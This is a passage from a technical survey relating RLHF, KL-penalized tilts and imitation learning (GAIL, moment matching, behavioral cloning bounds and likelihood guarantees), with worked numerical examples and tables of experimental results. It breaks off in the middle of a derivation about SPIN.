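| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Each row has the highest possible reward for its KL divergence. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes this property of tilts and traces their form to information theory from the 1960s and 1970s.

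In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat q as a prior belief, exp(r/β) as evidence, and the tilt as the updated belief. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, even if the reward is perfect. They argue that RLHF works more because of the penalty than because it maximizes reward, since maximizing reward alone degrades text, while some methods that only minimize a divergence work well. They also argue that the full distribution is useful even in translation, where someone may want only the best output, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most likely output is often poor.

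In RLHF experiments, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern Korbak and colleagues could not explain. A short derivation, not from their paper, may explain it. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model, a small tilt of strength λ raises the average reward by about λσ² and produces a KL divergence of about λ²σ²/2, so the gain is about σ√(2 × KL). In the example, this predicts a gain of 0.46 at the matching policy, and the actual gain is 0.50. However, the derivation compares exact optima at different values of β, while the experiments followed models during training.

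### Where the equivalence breaks down

Nobody can compute the tilt of a language model by listing its responses. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO only approximate it. Writing one token at a time doesn't remove the difficulty. In the method of Ziebart and colleagues, an action's probability depends on the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that begin with it. Applied to text (a derivation), the tilt's probability for the next token is proportional to

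q(token) × the average of exp(λ · φ) over all of q's continuations after that token

so each choice depends on an enormous number of possible endings.

A training run can also come close to the best RLHF objective and still be far from the tilt. By the identity above, the KL divergence from the tilt equals the shortfall in the objective divided by β. With β = 0.01, a shortfall of 0.05 gives a divergence of 5, more than twice the largest value in the table. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. A model whose training stops early can have the expert's average reward without being the closest policy that does.

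The direction of the divergence also affects which approximation a trainer gets. RLHF minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), which heavily penalizes the model for writing text to which the target assigns very low probability. Khalifa and colleagues minimize KL(π* ‖ π), which penalizes it for leaving out text that the target would produce. Both have the same solution if the model can represent the target exactly, but Go and colleagues point out that the best available models may differ if it can't. They compared four divergences on 13 tasks with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and none was best on every task. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure, often gave a good balance between meeting the goal and keeping the text varied.

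The reward must also be the same, and this is a bigger obstacle when there are several features, because changing β scales all their weights by the same factor. In the medical example, suppose the base model gives the four replies equally often and the reward counts helpfulness and brevity equally. At β ≈ 0.59 the policy gets the expert's average reward of 0.70, but its features are (0.7, 0.7) instead of (0.8, 0.6). To match both features, the trainer has to adjust the ratio of the weights as well as β. RLHF with a fixed reward model can therefore match the expert's average score on that model, but in general not the features behind the score.

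No positive β can produce some targets. In the three-response example, no policy can average 2.5, and the average reaches 2.0 only in the limit β → 0. A policy can average 0.3, but this is below the base model's average, so λ is negative and the trainer would have to penalize the reward. This could easily happen with a feature like length if the base model writes more than the expert does.

Even where both methods can reach the same policy, a change of units affects them differently. If a new reward model doubles every score in the example and the trainer keeps β at 1.12, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the average on the old scale rises from 1.0 to 1.5. A trainer who matches the expert would recompute the expert's average as 2.0 on the new scale, halve λ and get the same policy as before.

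### Two early uses on language models

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, used a tilt to correct language models whose generated text became much less predictable than the human text they had learned to imitate. They measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words that a model is choosing between. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text, but this rose to 61.2 when it continued its own text for 700 words. Perplexity also rose for three other models, with the smallest increase from 28.1 to 34.7.

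One proposal is to multiply the model's probabilities by exp(αf), where f is a measurement of a text, and choose the α that gives real text the highest likelihood. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to α is the average of f in real text minus its average in the corrected model's text, so the two averages are equal at the best α. The correction also improves the model's fit to real text, by an amount that grows with the square of the initial gap between the averages. The measurement f can be anything with bounded variance, including the output of a distinguisher, a program that tells real text from the model's.

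The exact correction requires a sum over all possible texts, so the researchers tested an approximation that takes less computation on an LSTM, an older type of neural network. It adjusts each word's probability according to how uncertain the model would be about the word after it. In long generations, perplexity fell by almost 20 points. Their theorem about the approximation covers only predictions one word ahead from real text, so the improvement in long generations is an experimental result.

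Khalifa and colleagues chose the averages to impose themselves. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women in only 7.4 percent of its biographies, and they set the target at 50 percent. To find λ, they sampled texts from the model, weighted each by exp(λ · φ), and adjusted λ until the weighted averages met the target. They then trained a second model to approximate the weighted distribution, and it wrote about women in 36.7 percent of its biographies (35.6 in the paper's running text).

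The shortfall came mostly from the second step. Reaching 50 percent requires multiplying the odds of a biography being about a woman by 12.5, and the trained model multiplied them by about 7.3. Results for four professions at once were similarly mixed:

| Share of biographies | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
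| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The rarest feature ended up furthest from its target, perhaps partly because a model trained on its own samples gets few examples of what it rarely writes.

They also compared their method with KL-penalized reinforcement learning on 17 tasks that each had a single yes-or-no requirement, such as using a certain word. Reinforcement learning met the requirement slightly more often, but its samples were less varied and its training was less stable. On a task that required very positive text, 4,418 of the 10,000 samples from reinforcement learning were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. At the exact optimum, the tilt for a yes-or-no feature multiplies the probability of every qualifying text by the same factor, so these texts keep their relative frequencies from the base model. The repetition therefore seems to be a failure to reach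 the optimum rather than a flaw in the objective.

### Is the preferred response an expert?

The connection also works in the other direction. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that RLHF already imitates an expert, namely the distribution of responses that people chose in comparisons. They model this distribution as a tilt, q · exp(r)/Z, and fit r by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the average of

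−r(chosen) + log Σ q(y) exp(r(y))

The sum runs over all possible responses. They approximate it by putting half of q's probability on the chosen response and half on the rejected one. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

−log [exp(r(chosen)) / (exp(r(chosen)) + exp(r(rejected)))]

This is the standard loss for training a reward model. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 then moves the policy toward the fitted tilt.

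Replacing a sum over all responses with a sum over two is a drastic approximation, and the equivalence can fail without it. In the constructed example with three responses, if people compare pairs drawn from the base model and prefer each response with exactly the probability that the standard loss assumes, the chosen responses have probabilities of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16, and their average reward is 0.69. With unlimited data, the reward model learns the true rewards, and RLHF with β = 1 reaches an average of 1.06, well above the average of the chosen responses that it would imitate if the equivalence held. Matching their average would take a β of about 2.7.

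Xiao and colleagues also designed a loss that trains a model to imitate the chosen responses without a separate reward model, and tested it on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model's summaries beat the chosen ones 60 percent of the time, and its dialogue replies won 65 percent of the time. A model that matched the distribution of chosen responses exactly would win about half of such comparisons, so even this model did not match it exactly.

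## What changed when a discriminator replaced the fixed features?

The guarantees so far cover only rewards built from features chosen in advance. In the medical example, a policy matched the expert on helpfulness and brevity but earned less reward when only replies with both qualities were useful. Researchers in imitation learning responded by replacing the short list of features with a much larger class of functions, often all those that a neural network of a certain size can compute. Training then searches this class for a function that separates the learner from the expert.

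### The largest gap over a class of functions

Let F be a class of functions that contains the unknown reward. The learner matches the expert's average on every function in F exactly when the largest gap is zero:

d_F(π_E, π) = max over f in F of |E_{π_E}[f] − E_π[f]|

If the largest gap is ε, the learner's reward is within ε of the expert's for any reward function in F. This largest gap is an *integral probability metric*, and the choice of F determines which one. If F contains the weighted sums of fixed features with a weight vector of length at most 1, the metric is the ordinary distance between feature expectations. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) lists others, including the total variation distance, where F contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance, where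 F contains all functions that change no faster than a fixed rate.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the case defined by a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two items are. A kernel implicitly assigns each item a list of features, possibly infinitely long, and k(x, y) is the dot product of two such lists. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) describes MMD as the distance between the averages of these lists. It is Abbeel and Ng's distance with a feature list that nobody has to write out, because the kernel is enough to compute it:

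MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent responses from the expert, and y and y′ are independent responses from the learner. Averaging the kernel over pairs of samples, excluding each sample's pairing with itself, gives an unbiased estimate of MMD², as in the formula in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026).

The constructed medical example shows how much the MMD depends on the kernel. The expert gave the four possible replies 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent of the time, and a learner with the same feature averages gave them 40, 40, 20 and 0 percent of the time. If the kernel is the dot product of the two features, the MMD is zero. If the kernel is instead 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise, the MMD is positive. Two replies from the expert are identical 36 percent of the time, as are two from the learner, but one from each is identical only 34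 percent of the time. So MMD² is 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.68 = 0.04 and the MMD is 0.2, which leaves the learner a difference to correct.

### Following the gradient of the worst case

The projection method solves a complete reinforcement learning problem for every new reward. Ho and colleagues replaced this with a small step. For the current policy, they find the reward in the class on which the learner trails the expert the most, and then adjust the policy slightly to earn more of it. For linear rewards, the worst-case weights have a simple formula,

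w = (μ_E − μ(π)) / ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂

which points in the same direction as the weights in the projection method. The result is one neural network policy instead of a mixture, but the method guarantees only a local optimum. Gradient estimates from rollouts are noisy, so the better of their two algorithms uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between one policy and the next.

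On 64 by 64 grids, a simpler version without TRPO reached at least 98 percent of the performance of a method that finds the global optimum. On a grid with 65,536 states, it took about 4 minutes, while that method averaged 10. The TRPO version also learned to drive in a simulator from 610 sensor readings. Ho and colleagues considered its driving similar to the human demonstrations, but its speed didn't always match. It averaged 148 kilometers per hour when imitating an aggressive driver who averaged 158, but only 110 when imitating an evasive driver who averaged 150.

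Their rewards were still linear in chosen features. At the end of the paper, they compared the worst-case reward to the adversary in a *generative adversarial network*, a 2014 method in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They suggested that a large enough class of adversaries could make exact imitation possible.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

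Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, known as GAIL, developed this idea. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted number of times it takes action a in state s:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s | π)

A policy's average total reward is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, where ρ_π is the policy's occupancy measure. Its feature expectation is the same sum with φ in place of r. A policy that matches the expert on every function of states and actions therefore has the same occupancy measure as the expert. Only one policy has a given occupancy measure, so a perfect match would reproduce the expert's policy.

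Ho and Ermon prove that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning, produces exactly this match. The learned reward consists of the Lagrange multipliers for the matching constraints, much like the weights λ in an exponential tilt. An exact match is useless with real data because a limited set of demonstrations contains almost none of the possible state-action pairs, and a learner that matched it exactly could never visit the others.

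GAIL uses a softer measure based on a *discriminator*, a classifier D that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the expert. The learner and the discriminator play the game

min over π, max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_{π_E}[log(1 − D(s, a))]

with an optional bonus for high entropy. The best discriminator for a given policy is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_{π_E}). Substituting it into the formula gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from constants. Training alternates between the two players:

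1. Generate rollouts from the current policy.
2. Take a gradient step that makes D better at separating the rollouts from the demonstrations.
3. Take a TRPO step that raises the policy's total reward, with −log D(s, a) as the reward at each step, and return to step 1.

In the medical example, each reply is a single action, so ρ is the probability of the reply. When the learner matches only the feature averages, the best discriminator gives a reward of 0.81 for a helpful, brief reply, 0.56 for a helpful, long one and 0.41 for an unhelpful, brief one. If the learner matched the expert exactly, every reply would get log 2 ≈ 0.69. The helpful, long reply gets less than this because the learner gives it more often than the expert does, regardless of how useful it is to the parent. The reward for an unhelpful, long reply is unlimited because the expert sometimes gives one and the learner never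 does. A discriminator's reward measures how the current learner differs from the expert, so it changes whenever the learner does.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is not an integral probability metric, because total variation is the only nontrivial distance that is both an integral probability metric and a KL-like divergence, as Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove. But a real discriminator is a network with limited capacity, so *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) analyzes GAIL as minimizing an integral probability metric over the functions the network can represent.

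### What the control experiments found

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid robot run. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on the true reward and recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared GAIL with three other methods. The first was *behavioral cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions, as SFT does for text. The other two used the policy-gradient method of Ho and colleagues with linear rewards, one with Abbeel and Ng's class of weights and the other with Syed and Schapire's.

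| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Behavioral cloning | Abbeel–Ng class | Syed–Schapire class | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 |
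| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | | | −67.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.1 | −4.8 | | | −8.3 |

With fixed features, a few demonstrations were enough for expert performance on Cartpole and Hopper. On Ant, a four-legged robot, both linear methods did far worse than random actions, which score −70. Even 25 demonstrations did not fix this, so the features are a more likely cause than a lack of data. This fits Ho and Ermon's argument that apprenticeship learning fails to imitate the expert when no reward in its class explains the expert's behavior.

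Behavioral cloning kept improving with more data on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, and it was better than GAIL on Reacher, a robot arm that moves to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL's Reacher policies scored worse than random actions, which scored −43. An entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32, still well below cloning's. The scores for the larger robots may be less reliable because they appear to come from one trained policy per setting, while the scores for Reacher and the classic tasks average seven policies.

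GAIL needs few demonstrations but many rollouts from the learner, whereas behavioral cloning needs no rollouts. Four demonstrations contain about 200 state-action pairs, but training on HalfCheetah or Ant used 25 million pairs from rollouts. Ho and Ermon say that reinforcement learning needed a comparable number to train the expert from the true reward.

### Which moments to match

A learner trained without its own rollouts gets no information about where its mistakes lead. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies imitation methods by whether they use these rollouts and by which moments they match. Besides rewards, the classification uses the *action value* Q(s, a), the total reward from taking action a in state s and then following some policy to the end of the episode.

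| Moments | Where the comparison takes place | What the trainer needs | Largest gap to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The learner's whole rollouts against the expert's | Demonstrations and rollouts | Order εT |
| Off-policy action value | The learner's actions in states from the demonstrations | Demonstrations only | Order εT² |
| On-policy action value | The learner's actions in states from its own rollouts | Rollouts and an expert who can say what to do in any state | Order εHT |

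Apprenticeship learning and GAIL match reward moments, and behavioral cloning matches off-policy action-value moments. DAgger, in which the expert repeatedly corrects the learner's rollouts, matches on-policy action-value moments. T is the horizon, and ε is the largest average gap per step that a discriminator can find, with all functions scaled to a similar range. H is the *recoverability* constant, which limits how much a single action can change the expert's later total. It is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from any mistake.

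The proof for reward moments is short. Let J be a policy's average total reward over T steps, and let F contain the true reward r:

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_{π_E}[Σ r(s_t, a_t)] − E_π[Σ r(s_t, a_t)]

≤ max over f in F of (E_{π_E}[Σ f(s_t, a_t)] − E_π[Σ f(s_t, a_t)])

≤ εT

The first inequality holds because r is one of the functions in F, and the second follows from summing the definition of ε over T steps. Swamy and colleagues' version has an extra factor of 2 because they halve the functions in F. The result applies to any algorithm that matches reward moments, and the number of states does not appear in it.

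A reward is at most 1 in size, but an action value can be as large as T because one action can affect every later reward. A scaled error of ε in action values can therefore reduce the total reward by εT for each step, or εT² over all T steps. If the expert can recover quickly, one action changes the later total by at most H, and the loss falls to εHT.

Swamy and colleagues use the example of a cliff to show that the quadratic bound can't be improved. One wrong action, which the expert never takes, sends the learner over the edge, and it then loses 1 point at every step. Suppose T is 100 and ε is 0.001. A learner that falls at the first step with probability εT = 0.1 loses 10 points on average. In the demonstrated states, it makes this mistake only at the first of the 100 steps, so its average error per step is 0.001, and a method that uses only those states would accept the policy. Comparing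 rollouts gives an error of 0.1 per step, because the learner is at the bottom in a tenth of them. Reducing that error to 0.001 requires the learner to fall in only one of every 1,000 rollouts, which lowers its average loss to 0.1 points.

Asking the expert for advice doesn't help at the bottom of the cliff, since the expert couldn't climb out either. H is as large as T there, so the on-policy bound is quadratic too. In another of Swamy and colleagues' examples, the learner can wander into a state the expert never demonstrated, but the expert can leave it in one step. H is 1 in that case, so a learner that can ask for advice gets a linear bound.

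The same ε is harder to reach with some moments than with others, so the bounds alone don't establish which method is better. A learner that has a small probability κ of stepping off the cliff at every step loses about κT²/2 points in total, however it was trained. Swamy and colleagues prove a result of this order and conclude that neither rollouts nor expert advice is a "silver bullet" when recovery is impossible. Xu and colleagues also found a linear bound for GAIL and a quadratic one for behavioral cloning, using the discounted horizon 1/(1 − γ), and they likewise warn that this doesn't make GAIL better overall. These results don't establish whether text contains such cliffs.

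Reward matching also has a harder search problem. If every action leads to a new state, as in text, a learner choosing between two actions at each of 20 steps has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths to consider. An action-value method can take the 20 states as given and choose between two actions in each, which makes 40 options in all.

In simulated robot tasks, Swamy and colleagues' reward-matching method, AdRIL, did better than GAIL in every environment they tried. AdRIL rewards behavior by its average similarity to the demonstrations minus its average similarity to past rollouts. This function attains the MMD, and the trainer can compute it without training a discriminator network. Behavioral cloning also reached the expert's level with enough data, but on HalfCheetah AdRIL needed far fewer demonstrations.

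### A larger class covers more rewards but costs more

In another experiment by Swamy and colleagues, an expert steered a drone around trees, sometimes left and sometimes right. A learner that matched the average steering action flew straight into a tree, even with expert corrections. When the researchers chose moments that rewarded swerving in either direction, the learner got through the forest. A large class of functions could contain such a function without anyone having to think of it.

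*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows that a class of single-neuron networks can be enough to detect every difference between two distributions. If two distributions have the same average for each of these functions, they also have the same average for any weighted sum of them, and such sums can approximate any continuous function. But this applies only when the averages match exactly. With a weak class, the measured gap can be tiny even when the distributions are very different. Adding functions never reduces the measured gap, so a small gap is better evidence of good imitation when the class is large.

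A larger class of features also needs more data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard concentration bound, implies that 50 × ln(40N) demonstrations are enough to estimate the averages of N yes-or-no features to within 0.1, all at once and with 95 percent confidence. That is about 220 demonstrations for two features and 880 for a million. But if the class contains every yes-or-no function of just 1,000 possible responses, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and the number is about 35,000. It grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, so for text it is far too large to be practical.

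With so many functions, a discriminator can memorize the demonstrations. Two batches of long replies from the same expert would probably have no reply in common, so a function that is 1 on the first batch and −1 everywhere else would separate them perfectly. This is why samples cannot reliably estimate total variation in general. For the Wasserstein distance, Sriperumbudur and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks as n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions, when d is above 2. Halving that bound in 10 dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data, whereas halving the bound for MMD with a bounded kernel takes four times as much in any number of dimensions.

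Xu and colleagues' bound for GAIL adds up how badly the best available policy fits the demonstrations, how far training stopped short of that policy, and an estimation error that grows with the richness of the discriminator class. A simpler class reduces the estimation error, but the bound then covers fewer functions and may exclude the true reward. More recent theory also limits how rich the reward class can be. The guarantees in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) assume that, for any chosen precision, a finite number of functions can approximate the whole class.

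A discriminator also makes optimization harder. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes two problems with adversarial imitation in robot control. The policy has to optimize a reward that changes whenever the discriminator does. And if the discriminator becomes perfect, it gives all the learner's behavior the same score, so the policy gradient vanishes and the learner gets no signal about which attempts came closest to the expert's.

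## Do the guarantees against compounding errors carry over to text?

Training against a discriminator requires fresh rollouts throughout, which take a lot of computation for a language model. The main theoretical reason to use them is to limit compounding errors. When a learner only copies the expert's actions, these errors can widen the gap between its performance and the expert's from order εT to order εT², a 500-fold difference for a 500-token reply.

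These bounds describe the worst case, and text is easier than that because its transitions are known and deterministic. But text also offers less chance to undo mistakes. A driver who drifts toward the shoulder can steer back, whereas a language model normally can't delete a token. It can write a correction, but the mistake stays in the reply. The usual argument for rollouts is that the learner sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this argument doesn't obviously apply to a model that can't backtrack.

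### Likelihood fits whole responses

The classical analysis counts errors one step at a time. But because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, SFT is also maximum likelihood over whole responses, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze it that way. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's distribution P and the expert's distribution Q,

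D² = Σ (√P(ζ) − √Q(ζ))²

where ζ is a prompt with a complete response. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. Let Π be a finite class of |Π| policies that includes the expert. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in Π that gives n demonstrations the highest likelihood satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the squared distance is at most 0.0034, whether the responses have 10 tokens or 10,000.

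If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same response to a prompt, the learner's average total reward J satisfies

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 4R × D²

where R is the largest total reward that a response can earn. The proof considers the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a response. This probability is the same along the expert's text as along the learner's, because the two texts are identical until the first disagreement. The proof therefore never has to convert errors in the expert's states into errors in the learner's, which is where the classical argument picks up an extra factor of T.

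This is consistent with the earlier cliff example, where an error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps gave a loss of εT² = 10 points. The learner's error per response was 0.1 and each fall lost it 100 points, which also gives 10. The loss is quadratic in T only if ε stays fixed as T grows. Maximum likelihood controls the error per response, so in this example ε shrinks as the horizon gets longer.

### What the guarantee requires

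The guarantees still depend on how rewards scale with length and on whether the expert varies its responses. In the table, L is log |Π|, and the entries leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Largest gap to the expert | One score from 0 to 1 per response | Up to 1 point per token |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert | L/n | TL/n |
| Expert that varies its responses | √(L/n) | T√(L/n) |

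A physician answering a parent would not use the same words every time, so the second row, for stochastic experts, usually applies to text. With a single score per reply, the gap still doesn't grow with the reply's length. In the numerical example it is at most about 0.06, compared with 0.014 for a deterministic expert. With a separate reward for every token, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed error is again proportional to T².

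The bottom row is pessimistic when the expert's responses vary in wording but not much in quality. Foster and colleagues show that the slow term is proportional to σ, where σ² is at most the variance of the expert's total reward. If every reply earns the same reward, σ is zero and the rate matches the faster one from the deterministic case, up to a logarithmic factor.

They also prove that even a learner that can consult the expert during its own rollouts can't improve on the rates in the right-hand column for every class of policies. It can do better for some classes, especially those with separate parameters for each step, where L grows with T. Transformers use the same weights at every position, so this exception is less relevant to language models.

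However, L can grow with length for other reasons. In simulated walking and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps, and the gap to the expert did not grow. They then trained a small transformer, the expert, to complete sequences of brackets with every bracket closed in the right order, and used its output to train a second transformer of the same architecture. The class contained the expert, and each response earned a single score of 0 or 1, but the gap grew with length. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy, and the expert's weights did get larger. If this is right, the theorem holds but doesn't guarantee that longer text is equally easy to imitate.

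### When the model can't represent the expert

The expert may lie outside the policy class Π. For example, a physician may have knowledge that the model lacks, or a small model may be unable to reproduce a larger model's distribution. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that maximizing likelihood can then produce a much worse policy than the best one in Π.

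Suppose policy A matches the expert on 99 percent of prompts but is badly wrong on the rest, where its KL divergence from the expert is 2 per token. Policy B is slightly wrong everywhere, with a divergence of 0.015 per token. With unlimited data, SFT yields the policy with the lower total divergence.

| Tokens per response | KL, policy A | KL, policy B | D², policy A | D², policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
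| 10 | 0.2 | 0.15 | at most 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.5 | at most 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 15 | at most 0.02 | 1.95 |

SFT picks B every time. A's squared distance can't exceed 0.02 because only 1 percent of prompts contribute to it, while B's small errors add up with every token. In general, Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the best policy in the class has a squared distance of ε², SFT can end up with a policy whose squared distance grows on the order of ε²T until it nears the maximum. SFT can do even worse if some policies give zero probability to tokens the expert uses, since a single such token makes the loss infinite and rules out an otherwise excellent policy.

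How much this matters depends on the reward. For text, B's largest shortfall from the expert, over all rewards between 0 and 1, equals the total variation distance between their output distributions. At 1,000 tokens, B would therefore score at least 0.97 below the expert on some reward. But that reward might measure only tiny differences in word frequencies, and B could still match the expert on helpfulness and brevity.

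A better token-level loss may not solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that fits a policy one position at a time can lose a factor proportional to T, even if it knows the expert's exact probabilities up to that position. It is unclear how much this theorem matters in practice. Its example uses separate parameters for every position, and the best policy's squared distance is only 2⁻ᵀ, so even T times that is tiny.

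The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, avoids the growth with T. For each pair of policies, it takes the ratio of the probabilities they give to each complete demonstration and converts it to a score between −1 and 1. It then picks the policy that does best in its worst comparison with another policy. In the example with 1,000 tokens, A gives the demonstration a higher probability than B on almost 99 percent of prompts. However badly A does on the other prompts, each counts against it by at most one point, so the method picks A. This is a min-max problem, like training against a discriminator, but it needs only demonstrations. So in principle, the growth with T can be avoided without rollouts even when the model can't represent the expert.

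The obstacle is computational. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor to one that grows more slowly than every power of T, even for simple models with fixed features. The result doesn't rule out a factor such as √T. It also doesn't cover a student model that has access to its teacher's token probabilities, which is common when developers train a small model to imitate a large one.

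### Moments that nobody chose

SFT is itself a form of moment matching. Suppose a model's probability for the next token is proportional to exp(θ · φ), where φ describes the text with that token added. As Rohatgi and colleagues derive, the gradient of the log-likelihood adds up the following difference over every position in the demonstrations:

φ(text with the expert's token) − average φ(text with the model's token)

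If nothing else limits the weights, the model's feature totals equal the expert's at the optimum. The text before each token always comes from the expert, so the model matches the expert's features only one token ahead.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) extends the idea to k tokens and to features that nobody has to choose. It defines a *distinguisher* as a function d that reads a prefix and the next k tokens and outputs 0 or 1. The *advantage* of d is its average on the model's continuations minus its average on the real ones, with prefixes taken from real documents. An advantage is therefore a difference between two moments. If no distinguisher in a class has an advantage above ε, the model matches every moment in that class to within ε. This criterion uses the integral probability metric of the previous section, with bounded distinguishers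 as the class F.

The theorem covers recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. If the trainer minimizes next-token loss over large enough networks, the trained network matches the data to within ε on every distinguisher that is an RNN of limited size and running time.

The main step is a boosting lemma. If a distinguisher has advantage α, it can improve the model q through an exponential tilt:

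q′(next k tokens) = q(next k tokens) × exp(−α × d) / Z

The tilt makes continuations with d = 1 less likely, since the model produces them too often. For a single window of k tokens, a short derivation (not the paper's own proof) shows why this must reduce the loss. Let m be the average of d in the data, so that its average under the model is m + α. The average log-likelihood of the data rises by −αm − log Z. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded variables, gives log Z ≤ −α(m + α) + α²/8, so the gain is at least

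α² − α²/8 = 7α²/8

Suppose 2 percent of real continuations contradict the prefix, compared with 12 percent of the model's, so α is 0.1. The tilt lowers the model's rate to 11.0 percent and improves the log-likelihood by 0.0095 per window. In a long document the windows overlap, so Cao and Vempala sort them into k sets of non-overlapping windows and tilt the best set. This reduces the average loss per token by at least α²/(4k).

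The trainer can rule out a distinguisher without searching for one, by training models of two sizes. If a distinguisher with an advantage above ε existed for the smaller model, a somewhat larger network could include it and reduce the loss by more than ε²/(4k). So if the larger model doesn't improve by that much, no such distinguisher exists. The loss can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of sizes can fail this test. If the starting size is chosen at random, training two sizes is enough at least 90 percent of the time.

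For distinguishers of size at most ℓ, the model's size is

O( k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ )

which doesn't depend on the length of the document. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 16. Running time is a much bigger problem. The construction goes through every possible continuation of k tokens and repeats this at each boosting step, so for a small vocabulary its running time is τ × (k2ᵏ)^O(k/ε²), where τ limits the distinguisher's running time. Cao and Vempala think that exponential time is unavoidable for some data. If documents consist of a large number followed by its prime factors, a small distinguisher can multiply the factors to check them, but a model that completes such documents correctly has to factor the number.

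The theorem is also hard to apply directly to a training run. With k = 50 and ε = 0.1, the trainer would have to detect an improvement of 0.00005 in the loss per token. The theorem assumes exact minimization on the true distribution, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents this would take. Because the advantage is an average over positions, a distinguisher that checks only the first window of a 1,000-token document can find a gap there of up to 1,000ε. The guarantee also doesn't directly cover text that follows several windows of the model's own writing, because the prefixes in the theorem are real text.

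### Why rollouts still help

Even so, training on rollouts often produces better language models than training on fixed data alone. Swamy and colleagues find this puzzling, because in idealized conditions the two should give the same result. They mostly study learning from preferences. Suppose the scores a reward model can give are exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies. Fitting the reward to human comparisons is then the same problem as fitting a policy to them. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus turns a reward r into the policy exp(r)/Z. If r is already the log-probability of some policy, the result is that same policy, which direct training would also have found.

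They prove a similar result for demonstrations. A method called SPIN trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own rollouts. In a linear version of it, the rollouts contribute a term proportional to

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

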